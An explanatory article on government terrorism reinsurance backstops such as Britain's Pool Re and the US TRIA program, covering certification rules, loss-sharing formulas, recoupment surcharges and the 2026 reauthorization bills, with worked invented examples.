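# Government Terrorism Reinsurance: Expected Losses, Claims Paid, and Whether the Model Suits AI Catastrophes

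## What a government terrorism backstop is and why governments created them

A government terrorism backstop is a state's promise to pay part of the insured losses from terrorist attacks, above the amount it leaves to private insurers. Businesses still buy cover from ordinary insurers, which settle the claims. The state pays only if it has officially recognised an attack as terrorism and the losses are large enough. The whole arrangement is called a scheme. A scheme is called a pool if insurers pay premiums into a common fund that pays claims before the state does.

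The main examples are Pool Re, a British reinsurer owned by its member insurers and backed by a UK Treasury guarantee, and the program that the US Treasury runs under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA). Many other countries have similar programs. *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2016), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, compared 16 programs.

### Dividing a large loss

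Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 commercial buildings in one city against terrorism, each for $2 million. (All figures here are invented.) Each owner pays a yearly premium of $2,000, so the insurer collects $2 million a year. If a truck bomb destroyed fifty of the buildings, the insurer would owe $100 million, or fifty years of premiums. An insurer with $30 million of capital would fail and leave most of those owners unpaid.

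So the insurer buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Under the contract, the insurer pays the first 10 million dollars of loss in any year, called its retention, and the reinsurer pays the next 40 million. Any loss above 50 million dollars falls on the insurer if there is no backstop, and on the state if there is one. With a backstop, the truck bomb costs the insurer 10 million, the reinsurer 40 million and the state 50 million. An attack that destroys four buildings costs 8 million dollars, and the insurer pays all of it. Reinsurers can also buy cover for themselves, called retrocession, and Pool Re does this on a large scale.

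What is each party's share of the risk worth? Say a model puts the chance of the 8 million dollar attack at 5 percent a year and the chance of the 100 million dollar attack at 1 percent, with nothing else possible. The average annual loss is the mean yearly loss over a very long run of years:

0.05 × 8 million + 0.01 × 100 million = 1.4 million dollars.

The insurer's share of the average annual loss is 0.5 million (0.05 × 8 million + 0.01 × 10 million), the reinsurer's is 0.4 million and the state's is 0.5 million. A premium must exceed the average annual loss because it must also cover staff, claims handling and the capital the insurer keeps in reserve for a bad year.

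The return period is the average interval between losses of at least a given size. Here the 100 million dollar loss has a return period of 100 years, which means a 1 percent chance in any single year, so two such attacks could come in one decade. The state's promise costs it half a million dollars a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100. The chance of twenty years in a row without a state payment is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 percent. A record that long without a payment is therefore likely, and it doesn't show that the promise was worthless or free.

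### Why terrorism is hard to insure privately

The example's weak point is its assumption that the large attack has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, which nobody knows to be true. If the chance were 2 percent, the state's average annual loss would double, but twenty years would still pass without a large attack about two times in three. Two decades of experience would therefore hardly help anyone tell the two cases apart. Fire insurers don't have this problem because they see enough fires every year to correct their estimates.

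Baird Webel, an insurance specialist at the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, told a House subcommittee that private firms have little information on terrorism risk because attacks are rare and governments keep much of what they know about threats secret (*The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, 2025). Attackers also adapt. A bomber who finds barriers around one tower may pick another, so protective measures reduce risk less than they would against a hurricane, and models that work for storms work less well for terrorism. Jörg Stapf, who runs the German terrorism insurer Extremus, says in *The Terrorism Pool Index 2026* (2026), a survey of national schemes by the insurance broker WTW, that loss probabilities are unstable because they move with international relations, and that past trends are of limited use.

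Terrorism losses are also concentrated. Ordinary insurance works because only a few customers have large losses in any one year. A large bomb hits many neighbouring customers at once and leads to claims for property damage, lost business income, liability and injury to employees. Injury to employees is the most awkward of these for insurers in the United States. State laws require workers' compensation policies to cover terrorism without any limit on the amount, according to the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office in its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), so an insurer cannot exclude even the most extreme causes of loss.

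Some terrorism risks are still insurable, and the difficulty is mainly with very large losses. At the start of 2026 Extremus raised the minimum insured sum for new customers from 25 million to 50 million euros and left smaller risks to the regular insurance market. Webel also notes that American insurers often include terrorism cover without a specific charge, which suggests they think the risk is slight for some customers. Private insurers will readily cover the 8 million dollar attack in the example, but they are reluctant to cover the 100 million dollar one, especially if they can't find a reinsurer to share it.

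### Britain: reinsurers leave in 1992

Until the early 1990s, insurers in Great Britain included terrorism cover in commercial property policies at no extra charge. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, then began to set off large bombs in English cities. In *Pool Re*, an article in the London business newspaper City AM, Pool Re's chief executive, Tom Clementi, says the April 1992 bombing of the Baltic Exchange in London finally led private insurers to withdraw cover.

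Terrorism cover in Britain broke down after large European reinsurers withdrew their protection, according to the account that Neil Hamilton, the minister in charge of the bill that followed, gave the House of Commons on 13 May 1993 (Hansard, 1993). In November 1992 British insurers announced that from 1 January they would no longer cover industrial and commercial property against terrorism. On 21 December the government announced that it would act as reinsurer of last resort from the same date. Parliament had still not passed the bill when another IRA bomb exploded at Bishopsgate, in the City of London, and the government arranged for the cover to be backdated to 1 January to include it. Northern Ireland stayed outside the scheme because it already had a compensation system, whose roots Hamilton traced back 300 years.

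Hamilton mentioned a sharp worldwide contraction in reinsurance as the background. Lord Clinton-Davis, speaking for the opposition in the Lords debate of 27 May, also in Hansard (1993), went further and attributed the shortage to a run of catastrophes "not confined to terrorism". If terrorism was merely the least attractive business in a bad year, private cover should have returned when the reinsurance market recovered, and the state could have withdrawn. Ministers planned on that basis, calling the arrangement temporary and expecting it to cost the taxpayer nothing over its lifetime.

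They were wrong that the British scheme, Pool Re, would be temporary. *Terrorism insurance* (Nájera, 2011), a presentation by an official of the Spanish scheme, lists it as permanent, and it still has an unlimited Treasury guarantee. So far they have been right that it would not need the government's money. According to its latest annual report (Pool Re, 2026), it has never drawn on any.

### The United States: September 11 and the law of 2002

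American insurers had also covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies, mostly without mentioning it. The attacks of September 11, 2001 caused insured losses of about 59 billion dollars in 2024 money, according to the Federal Insurance Office. Webel told the subcommittee that this was roughly four times the property insurance losses from the other 19 of the 20 largest terrorist attacks combined. Reinsurers bore about two-thirds of the September 11 losses, or nearly 40 billion dollars.

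Reinsurers and insurers then moved to drop terrorism cover, as their British counterparts had done nine years before. Insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude terrorism, and most regulators had agreed by early 2002, according to *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (Hemenway, 2026). Federal policymakers worried less about the insurers than about their customers. Banks often will not lend on a building without insurance, so a gap in cover could stop construction and property sales even far from any likely target. TRIA's text gives this as a reason for the law.

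Congress passed TRIA in November 2002 as a three-year measure, to give private insurers time to collect data, reset their prices and add capacity. It has since extended the law four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, and the program now runs to the end of 2027. The program lapsed once, for 12 days, before the 2015 extension became law. The House passed a further seven-year extension in June 2026 and the Senate passed one on 28 September, but *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that the two texts still differed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) finds that insurers have greatly expanded their financial capacity, but that there has been "little apparent success" in finding a longer-term private solution.

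### Paying before and paying after

Both countries put the state above the private insurers. They differ in when the money comes in.

Pool Re collects money before attacks happen. Under the original rules, member insurers passed all their terrorism premiums to Pool Re, which invested them. If an attack used up the fund, Pool Re could charge its members a further levy, and only then turn to the government. It also owed a premium for the government's guarantee, normally 10 percent of what it took in, but did not have to pay any of this until the fund reached 1 billion pounds. By March 2026 the fund stood at 7.4 billion pounds.

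Hamilton justified charging for the state's reinsurance by telling the Commons that if it were free, no commercial reinsurer could ever compete with it and the arrangement would become permanent. Under TRIA, by contrast, American insurers pay nothing up front for federal reinsurance, though in return they must offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers. They keep the premiums that those customers pay, and there is no common fund. After an attack, the Treasury would reimburse insurers for part of their losses and then recover some or all of the money through surcharges on commercial policies, a process known as recoupment. Every commercial policyholder in the lines of insurance that TRIA covers would pay the surcharge, including those who had turned down terrorism cover.

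A pool is most vulnerable when it is new, because a large loss may come before it has built up reserves. In July 2022, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) considered whether a scheme modelled on Pool Re could cover cyberattacks. It noted that Pool Re had had nearly thirty years to build its reserves, and that a new scheme facing a more imminent threat would not have that cushion. The US program costs nothing in years without an attack, but it has no reserves. After an attack, the government must borrow or tax to pay, and the surcharges arrive while the economy is recovering.

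Other countries have combined these elements differently. France and Germany created their schemes before the United States did. Michel-Kerjan and Pedell's *Terrorism Risk Coverage in the Post-9/11 Era* dates the French scheme to December 2001 and the German one to September 2002. Spain's and South Africa's schemes are much older and grew out of domestic unrest. In the table, "guarantee" means a formal state promise to pay, which WTW's survey records for every scheme listed except South Africa's.

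| Country | Scheme | Founded | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | GAREAT | 2001 | Reinsurance pool of insurers, with a state guarantee |
| Germany | Extremus | 2002 | Specialist insurer that sells its own policies for large risks, with a state guarantee above its private reinsurance |
| Australia | ARPC | 2003 | Public reinsurance corporation with a premium fund, retrocession and a state guarantee of up to 10 billion Australian dollars |
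| Spain | Consorcio | 1941 | Public body that carries the whole risk itself; private insurers take none |
| South Africa | Sasria | 1979 | State-owned insurer that also covers riots and strikes; no formal guarantee |

### Three senses of "losses paid"

A scheme's record depends on whose payments one counts, and the same words can cover three sums:

- **Claims paid by insurers** are what policyholders receive from their insurance companies.
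- **Payments by a pool** are what the common fund pays to insurers that have claimed on it.
- **Payments by the state** are public money that leaves the treasury because of the backstop.

These overlap, so adding them up overstates the loss. If a pool on the British model replaced the reinsurer in the earlier example, the insurer would pay the building owners 100 million dollars after the truck bomb, the pool would pay the insurer 90 million, and the state would pay the pool 50 million. Those payments would total 240 million dollars for a loss of 100 million.

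The three senses can also give very different pictures of the same scheme. Pool Re has paid 634 million pounds in claims since 1993, while the state has paid nothing under its guarantee. By March 2026, Pool Re had paid the Treasury 2.37 billion pounds for that guarantee. The US program has no pool and has made no federal payment, but this doesn't show how much American insurers have paid in terrorism claims themselves. In Germany the first two senses coincide, since Extremus pays its own policyholders directly. In Spain, a public body carries the whole risk, so a payment by the scheme is hard to tell from a payment by the state.

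## Establishing when a scheme pays: definitions and official certification

The US program has made no federal payment because no Treasury Secretary has ever certified an act of terrorism. Attacks that almost everyone calls terrorism, including the Boston Marathon bombing, have happened in the United States since 2002. Whether a scheme pays therefore depends on certification, the official decision that an event is an act of terrorism for the purposes of the scheme, rather than on the everyday meaning of the word. Certification requires a legal definition and an official willing to apply it.

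### The American test

Under TRIA, the Secretary of the Treasury decides whether to certify an event as an act of terrorism. The Secretary must first consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, and cannot delegate the decision. Before 2015, the Attorney General and the Secretary of State both had to agree. The decision is final either way, and courts cannot review it.

The definition's first condition is circular, because the Secretary must certify that the event was "an act of terrorism". The Federal Insurance Office's 2026 report sets out the other conditions, which are more substantive.

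The act must be violent, or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure. Danger to property alone is enough, so an arson attack on an empty warehouse would meet this requirement. The office also accepts that the program can cover cyber losses from a certified act.

The damage must occur in the United States. The exceptions are certain aircraft and ships, and the premises of American diplomatic missions abroad.

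The act must also be the work of "an individual or individuals" who are trying to coerce the civilian population, or to influence the policy or conduct of the US government by coercion. Until 2007 they also had to be acting for a foreign person or foreign interest. That version would have excluded an attack like the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which an American carried out from hatred of the federal government. Congress dropped the foreign link but kept the requirement of a coercive purpose, which is the hardest part to prove. That requirement also rules out accidents, and presumably harm by an AI system that nobody directed.

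The Las Vegas shooting of October 2017 shows that certification depends on the attacker's purpose. A gunman fired from a hotel window into a concert crowd and killed 58 people that night. The FBI investigated for more than a year and found no clear motive. The hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, settled with the victims for up to 800 million dollars, most of it from liability insurers. Those losses were many times TRIA's minimum, but the Treasury Secretary had no basis for certifying the attack without evidence that the gunman was trying to coerce anybody.

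The Secretary may not certify an act unless its property and casualty insurance losses exceed the minimum of 5 million dollars. In 2021 the Treasury clarified that this total includes losses that insurers would have owed but for exclusions and deductibles, because the aim is to measure the size of the event. Suppose a bomb does 8 million dollars of damage to insured shops, and half of that damage is in shops that turned down terrorism cover. Insurers would pay no more than 4 million dollars, but the event would count as 8 million and exceed the minimum.

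Under the last condition, the Secretary may not certify an act committed in the course of a war declared by Congress, except for workers' compensation coverage. This exclusion is narrow because Congress last declared war in 1942, and American forces have fought many wars since then on other authority. But private policies usually have their own war exclusions, which often apply to undeclared wars. An attack could therefore qualify for certification and still leave a property owner in a dispute with the insurer.

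### What a certificate changes for a policyholder

Certification alone does not release federal money. The program pays only in years when certified losses exceed 200 million dollars, the program trigger. The Secretary could certify a 50 million dollar attack, and if it were the only one that year, the Treasury would owe nothing.

The certificate would still matter a great deal to the owners of the damaged buildings. Insurers must offer cover for certified acts on terms that do not differ materially from the rest of the policy, but customers can refuse it. Insurers then write the customer's choice into the contract, often by reference to certification, so the same certification can bring one business's damage within its policy and exclude its neighbour's. The table assumes a property policy that would otherwise cover the damage.

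| What the policy provides | Secretary certifies | Secretary does not certify |
|---|---|---|
| Customer accepted terrorism cover; no other terrorism exclusion | Pays | Pays |
| Customer accepted cover for certified acts; all other terrorism excluded | Pays | Does not pay |
| Customer refused cover; only certified acts excluded | Does not pay | Pays |
| All terrorism excluded | Does not pay | Does not pay |

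The customers in the third row want the Secretary to leave the event uncertified. Buyers who don't want their coverage to depend on the Secretary can look for a standalone policy, which covers only terrorism, with its own definition of terrorism. The Federal Insurance Office counts these "non-certified" policies separately from standalone policies that follow TRIA.

### Boston, 2013

On 15 April 2013, brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev set off two home-made bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon. The bombs killed three people and injured more than 260. The next day, President Obama called the bombing an act of terror. A federal jury later convicted Dzhokhar, the surviving brother, of using a weapon of mass destruction, among other crimes.

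The bombing seems to meet every condition that concerns the act itself. It was violent, and it happened in the United States. While hiding from the police in a boat, Dzhokhar wrote on its side that the US government was killing innocent Muslims and that the attacks would stop if the killing did, which is close to a textbook attempt to coerce a change in policy. Investigators did not establish that a foreign group had given the brothers orders, but certification had not required a foreign link since 2007.

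The Boston Marathon bombing probably went uncertified because too little of the insured loss counted under TRIA. Shops and restaurants on Boylston Street had broken windows and spoiled stock, and they lost more than a week of customers while the police kept the street closed as a crime scene. Their claims on property and casualty insurers appear to have totaled less than the 5 million dollars required for certification. Most of the insured cost was medical treatment for the wounded, and much of that fell on health insurers, whose losses don't count because TRIA doesn't cover health insurance. The Treasury never announced a decision either way, so this explanation is an inference, though a strong one.

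Until the Secretary decided whether to certify the attack, policyholders could not be sure they were covered. A restaurant owner who had refused terrorism cover had a valid claim as long as the attack was uncertified, but might lose it if the Secretary certified the attack. An owner with cover for certified acts only had no valid claim yet, but might gain one. The law set no deadline, so neither owner could know when the decision would come. An insurer that wanted to pay quickly had to decide for itself which version of the policy applied.

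Certification would not have helped everyone. Many of the Boston losses were income that businesses lost behind the police cordon, and such claims usually rest on a "civil authority" clause. A typical clause pays only if there is physical damage nearby, and only after a waiting period, commonly 72 hours. An undamaged café could therefore have had a weak claim even if the Secretary had certified the attack.

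The sums were small, and nobody has shown that the delay ruined a business. But Boston alarmed insurers and property owners because it suggested that after a larger attack, billions of dollars of claims would wait on an official who did not have to announce a decision. When Congress extended TRIA in 2015, it told the Treasury to study the certification process and then write rules for it, including a timeline. The rules require the Treasury to announce a review within 30 days of starting it, but set no deadline for finishing it.

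### The bills of 2026

The House bill to extend the program, H.R. 7128, would add that date. Its text appears in the Congressional Record (2026) for 29 June, the day the House passed it by 373 votes to 15, as Hemenway reported in *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034* (2026). It would change certification in several ways:

- The minimum loss would rise from 5 million to 10 million dollars for acts in 2029 or later.
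- The 30-day public notice, now only a Treasury rule, would become law.
- The Secretary would have 90 days from the notice to decide. If there was too little information, the Secretary could extend the review, but not beyond 365 days after the damage occurred.
- Once the deadline had passed, the Secretary could no longer certify the act.
- A certificate, once issued, would be irrevocable.
- The Treasury would regularly send Congress a list of the acts it had reviewed, with a short explanation for each one it did not certify.

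Suppose an attack happens on 1 March and the Treasury opens a review on 1 April. It must publish its notice by 1 May. If it publishes on that day, a decision is due by 30 July, or by 1 March of the next year if the Secretary extends the review. If there is no decision by the deadline, the attack counts as not certified. A restaurant owner who had refused terrorism cover could then be sure that no later certification would invalidate the claim.

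Mike Flood, the bill's sponsor, told the House that markets do not react well to uncertainty and that the current process allows plenty of it. French Hill, who chairs the Financial Services Committee, complained of a "clunky will-they/won't-they certification process". Emanuel Cleaver, the senior Democrat on the insurance subcommittee, also worried about favouritism. He cited reports that an employee of the federal disaster agency had used a political yard sign to decide who could get aid, and said the bill was designed to prevent anything similar under TRIA. His worry is reasonable because one political appointee makes the decision and no court can review it. The bill would make the appointee decide sooner and explain some refusals, but the decision still could not be appealed.

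The bill also has a gap, because its deadlines take effect only if the Secretary opens a review, and the bill does not require one. The Secretary may announce that an act is not under evaluation, but does not have to. If the Treasury never opened a review after another attack like the Boston Marathon bombing, policyholders would see no notice, no deadline and no entry on the list sent to Congress. They could draw conclusions from the silence, as they can today, but they would have no date after which certification was ruled out.

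A firm deadline can also pass before investigators establish a motive. The FBI took about fifteen months to finish its study of the Las Vegas gunman's motives. Had it found a political purpose, the bill's 365-day limit would already have ruled out a certificate. The American Public Power Association (2026), which represents publicly owned electricity utilities and supports the bill, reported that the bill's drafters had loosened the timetable at the Treasury's request.

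Some of the bill's supporters would have preferred to extend the programme unchanged. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which paid almost 8 billion dollars in claims after September 11, wrote to Flood that it favoured a "clean" extension because even seemingly minor changes could cause disruption. The US Chamber of Commerce also preferred a clean extension, but the National Association of Realtors welcomed the deadlines and argued that clearer signals from the Treasury would reduce uncertainty after an attack.

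The Senate chose the approach Lloyd's wanted. Senators introduced S. 4395, the *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), in April. Like the House bill, it extended the program to 2034. It also moved the recoupment dates to match, but did not address certification. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 28 September, and Hemenway reported in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026) that lawmakers would have to compromise or adopt one version.

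By early December 2026 there was no report that a reconciled bill had become law. One possible route was the annual defence authorisation bill, to which four senators had proposed S. 4395 as an amendment. But with just over two weeks left in the year's schedule, some key lawmakers feared that the defence bill would fail for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). If Congress passes nothing before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both bills lapse and the new Congress must begin again. The program would still continue until the end of 2027 under the present certification rules.

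### Britain and Australia certify small events

Britain's Treasury has certified 13 events since 1993, and the United States has certified none. These counts don't show how many insured terrorist attacks each country has had, because the British test has no minimum loss. Britain can therefore certify an attack too small for the US Treasury Secretary to consider.

The latest example is an arson attack on 23 March 2026, when attackers set fire to three ambulances at the Machzike Hadath Synagogue in North London and damaged the building. The Treasury certified it as an act of terrorism. Tom Clementi wrote in Pool Re's annual report that the case had given "helpful clarity around the coverage parameters" of the scheme. The losses would probably fall well short of 5 million dollars, so in the United States the Secretary could not have certified the same attack, even if the attackers had confessed.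 The attack may also cost Pool Re little, because insurers pay the first part of any loss themselves, but the policyholder's terrorism cover depends on the certificate.

The British definition is also narrower than the American one in whose acts it covers. The Reinsurance (Acts of Terrorism) Act 1993 covers people acting on behalf of, or in connection with, an organisation that uses force or violence to overthrow or influence a government. Parliament wrote those words with the IRA in mind, and they do not easily fit a lone attacker with no link to any group. The American definition covers such a person because it refers to "an individual or individuals". British insurers who think the Treasury has wrongly refused a certificate can take the question to a tribunal, which American insurers cannot do.

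In Australia a government minister declares a terrorist incident after consulting the Attorney-General. The Treasurer, Joe Hockey, made the first declaration one month after the siege of the Lindt café in Sydney. On 15 December 2014 Man Haron Monis, who had a long criminal record and a history of mental illness, took the café's customers and staff hostage. The siege lasted about 16 hours, and two hostages and Monis died. Police closed off the surrounding part of the city centre, and nearby businesses lost trade.

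Whether Monis was a terrorist was open to argument, since he had no real connection to the Islamic State group whose name he invoked. The coroner who investigated the deaths concluded in 2017 that he was. Monis had used extreme violence to influence the government and public opinion, which met the definition whether or not the group had inspired him. The Australian system had let Hockey decide within weeks, on the evidence available, and his decision has held up.

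Under the Terrorism Insurance Act 2003, an Australian declaration also cancels terrorism exclusions in the policies that the scheme covers, which an American certificate does not do. An owner who never thought about terrorism is then insured as if the exclusion were not there. Because a declaration could only add to what policyholders received, nobody in Sydney had a reason to hope that the minister would not make one, whereas some owners in Boston had a reason to hope against certification. The drawback is that Australian insurers cannot keep terrorism out of those policies, and their customers cannot save money by declining the cover.

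### When the attack qualifies and the loss does not

A certificate establishes what kind of event has happened, but for a claim to succeed, the policy must also cover the kind of loss that followed. Two kinds of loss have caused most of the problems.

The first is lost income without physical damage. On 3 June 2017 three men drove a van into pedestrians on London Bridge and then attacked people with knives in and around Borough Market, a food market nearby. They killed eight people. Nobody doubted that it was terrorism. The police sealed off the area and the market stayed shut for 11 days, so traders lost stock and income although their stalls were almost undamaged. Terrorism insurance did not help the traders who had it, because it covered lost income only if property damage had caused the loss.

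Pool Re could not fix this by itself. The 1993 Act allowed the Treasury to guarantee reinsurance only for property damage and the losses that followed from it. Parliament had planned for truck bombs, which wreck buildings, but a knife attack can empty a district just as thoroughly without damaging any. In the Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019, Parliament extended the guarantee to business interruption losses without property damage, and Pool Re then began to reinsure those losses.

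This cover is still an optional addition for insurers and their customers. In the year to March 2026, Pool Re offered better rates for it and, with the Treasury's consent, waived its general coverage rules for small and medium-sized businesses. Private reinsurers are only starting to share the risk. In March 2026 Pool Re added such losses to its retrocession program for the first time, up to 25 million pounds, which is less than 1 percent of the program's 2.75 billion.

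The other gap concerns nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological (NBCR) attacks. In the United States, it follows from the rule that terrorism cover must resemble the rest of the policy. An insurer that excludes nuclear contamination whatever the cause, including an accident at a power station, may exclude it from terrorism cover too. The federal program reimburses only what insurers owe, so it doesn't cover the excluded losses either.

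If a bomb spread radioactive dust over several blocks of an American city centre, insurers would probably pay for windows broken by the blast where the owners had terrorism cover. The dust would leave hundreds of other buildings intact but unusable for months or years. Many of their owners would have no claim, even if the Secretary certified the attack the same day, because their policies exclude NBCR losses. Some policies do cover these losses, and the Federal Insurance Office tracks the share of insured limits that is not wholly excluded. State laws forbid the exclusion in workers' compensation, so workers' compensation insurers would owe medical costs and lost wages for the people who worked in those buildings, while the buildings' insurers might owe very little.

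Pool Re widened its cover after September 11 to include chemical, biological and nuclear contamination. The French scheme also covers such attacks, but Germany's Extremus excludes them. A building contaminated in an attack that the government recognised as terrorism could therefore be fully insured in Paris but uninsured in Berlin.

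## Working out who pays each part of a loss

When an attack qualifies, insurers pay the claims of damaged businesses that have the relevant cover, and the scheme then divides the cost. The American scheme calculates each insurer's share separately and later collects money from commercial policyholders across the country. Pool Re divides losses into layers, and each layer starts to pay when the one below it runs out.

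### The American formula

The formula is in U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, the text of the law with all its amendments. It has four main terms:

- Each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20 percent of its eligible premium in the previous calendar year.
- Above the deductible, the Treasury pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays the other 20 percent.
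- The Treasury pays nothing unless the whole industry's insured losses from certified acts exceed the program trigger, 200 million dollars, in the calendar year.
- The Treasury pays nothing towards losses beyond 100 billion dollars in the year, the program's cap.

For an insurer with eligible premium P and losses L, the federal payment is 0.8 × (L − 0.2 × P), or zero if L is below the deductible. Suppose a certified attack in 2026 hits the customers of two insurers, one regional and one national. (The figures are invented.)

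| | Regional insurer | National insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible premium in 2025 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Deductible | $200 million | $4 billion |
| Losses from the attack | $700 million | $3 billion |
| Federal payment | $400 million | nothing |
| Insurer bears | $300 million | $3 billion |

The national insurer loses more than four times as much as the regional insurer but receives nothing, because its loss is only 15 percent of its yearly premium. The regional insurer's loss is 70 percent of its premium, and the federal payment reduces that to 30 percent. The formula protects insurers from losses that are large for their size, which might make them fail.

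An insurer's size therefore matters, and the Treasury measures it for the whole corporate group. Two companies count as one insurer if one controls the other, for instance by holding 25 percent of its voting shares. Without that rule, a large group could insure its riskiest buildings through a small subsidiary and have only a very low deductible.

Something similar is still possible through a captive, an insurer that a business sets up to cover its own risks. Suppose a property company's captive earns 5 million dollars of eligible premium a year, which gives it a deductible of 1 million dollars, and insures a 500 million dollar tower. If an attack destroyed the tower, the Treasury would owe the captive 80 percent of the remaining 499 million dollars, or about 399 million. A large commercial insurer with 2.5 billion dollars of eligible premium would bear the whole loss. Captives earned 17.4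 billion dollars of eligible premium in 2025, about 5 percent of the total, according to the Federal Insurance Office.

The program trigger poses a greater risk to small insurers. An insurer with 50 million dollars of eligible premium has a deductible of 10 million. If it loses 60 million, more than a year's premium, in an attack that costs the industry 190 million, it receives nothing. If the industry's total were 210 million, it would receive 40 million.

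Under a rule the Treasury issued in 2021, losses count towards the trigger only if insurers owe them, which is a stricter test than the one for the 5 million dollar certification minimum. Losses are also totalled by calendar year, so those from attacks in March and October of the same year are added together, but those from attacks on 20 December and the following 5 January are not.

### Recoupment from policyholders

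In the example, the Treasury has paid the regional insurer 400 million dollars and must by law recoup it. The amount it must recoup is the industry retention amount minus the losses that insurers bore themselves. For 2026, the industry retention amount is 58.7 billion dollars or the year's total insured losses, whichever is smaller. Here the losses total 3.7 billion dollars and insurers bore 3.3 billion, so the Treasury must recoup 400 million. It collects 140 percent of that, or 560 million dollars.

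That money comes from the surcharge on commercial policies, so even a dental practice in Nebraska would contribute, though it refused terrorism cover and its insurer paid no claims for the attack. If the Treasury spread the 560 million dollars evenly over the 327 billion dollars of eligible premium that insurers earned in 2025, the surcharge would be about 0.17 percent, or 17 dollars on a policy with a 10,000 dollar premium. The Treasury can vary the surcharge by line of insurance and by region, so a city office might pay more than the dental practice.

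The U.S. Treasury's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025) explains the 58.7 billion dollar threshold, which is the industry retention amount (IMARA). Eligible premium was 269.5 billion dollars in 2022, 291.4 billion in 2023 and 319.2 billion in 2024. The threshold is 20 percent of the average, 293.4 billion. It is therefore roughly what the industry would bear if an attack used up every insurer's deductible.

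For losses below the threshold, the Treasury must recoup everything it pays. Above it, recoupment is partly or wholly at the Secretary's discretion. These three invented cases for 2026 are in billions of dollars:

| Total insured loss | Insurers bear | Treasury pays | Treasury must recoup | Surcharges at 140 percent | Left to the Secretary's discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 42 | 0 |
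| 90 | 35 | 55 | 23.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 95 | 60 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

The 90 billion dollar attack leads to smaller compulsory surcharges than the 50 billion dollar one because the threshold is meant to have the government only lend the industry money after a moderate loss, but allow it to bear part of the cost of a very large one. The Treasury Secretary decides how much the government bears, and must weigh the cost to taxpayers against the state of the insurance market. Surcharges for discretionary recoupment cannot exceed 3 percent of premium a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. At 2025 premiums that is about 9.8 billion dollars a year, so recovering the 31.3 billion dollars in the 90 billion dollar case would take more than three years.

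Compulsory surcharges have no such limit, but the Treasury must finish collecting them by the end of September 2029. If the 50 billion dollar attack came on the last day of 2027, the Treasury would have 21 months to collect 42 billion dollars, or about 24 billion a year. That is more than 7 percent of eligible premium, on top of any price increases insurers made after the attack.

Both bills now before Congress would ease this by making the same changes to the recoupment dates. They are H.R. 7128, which the House passed as the *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and S. 4395 in the Senate. For the same attack, the deadline would move to September 2031 and the surcharge would fall to about 3.4 percent of premium. Neither bill would change the deductible, the trigger, the federal share, the cap or the 140 percent recoupment requirement.

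### Losses above the cap

Suppose an attack causes 130 billion dollars of insured losses, and the insurers concerned have 200 billion of eligible premium between them. Assume that each of them has used up its deductible. Then the division is:

- The insurers pay their deductibles, 40 billion dollars, and 20 percent of the next 60 billion. That makes 52 billion.
- The Treasury pays the other 80 percent of that 60 billion, or 48 billion dollars.
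- Nobody pays the last 30 billion, so it stays with the policyholders.

The cap limits what both insurers and the government owe. An insurer that has met its deductible is not liable for any part of the losses above 100 billion dollars. The Treasury would work out each insurer's share, and payments on claims would shrink in proportion. In this example, policyholders would receive about 77 percent of their insured losses, so a business with 10 million dollars of insured damage would get roughly 7.7 million.

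The Treasury would still have to recoup 6.7 billion dollars, the gap between the 58.7 billion threshold and the 52 billion that insurers bore. It would have to collect 140 percent of that amount, or 9.3 billion, in surcharges. Some of the businesses paying them would have had their own claims only partly paid.

The Secretary must tell Congress within 15 days of an attack whether losses are likely to pass the cap, and insurers must disclose the cap to customers when selling a policy. Congress could vote more money afterwards, but policyholders would have no right to it. The cap also overrides state law, so as worded it could reduce even workers' compensation, which the states require insurers to provide without limit.

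The cap has been 100 billion dollars since Congress set it in 2002, and it does not rise with inflation. That sum would be worth more than 175 billion today, so an attack of the same physical size is more likely to exceed the cap now than it was then.

### How the terms have changed

The first version of the program was much more generous to insurers. In 2003 the deductible was 7 percent of premium and there was no trigger. The table gives the terms each law set and the dates they applied.

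| Law | Deductible | Program trigger | Federal share | Industry retention amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 7% in 2003, 10% in 2004, 15% in 2005 | None | 90% | $10 billion in 2003, rising to $15 billion in 2005 |
| 2005 | 17.5% in 2006, 20% in 2007 | $50 million in 2006, $100 million in 2007 | 90% in 2006, 85% in 2007 | $25 billion in 2006, $27.5 billion in 2007 |
| 2007 | 20% | $100 million | 85% | $27.5 billion |
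| 2015 | 20% | Up by $20 million a year from 2016, to $200 million in 2020 | Down by one point a year from 2016, to 80% in 2020 | $29.5 billion in 2015, rising to $37.5 billion in 2019, then a three-year average of all deductibles |
| 2019 | 20% | $200 million | 80% | Three-year average of all deductibles |

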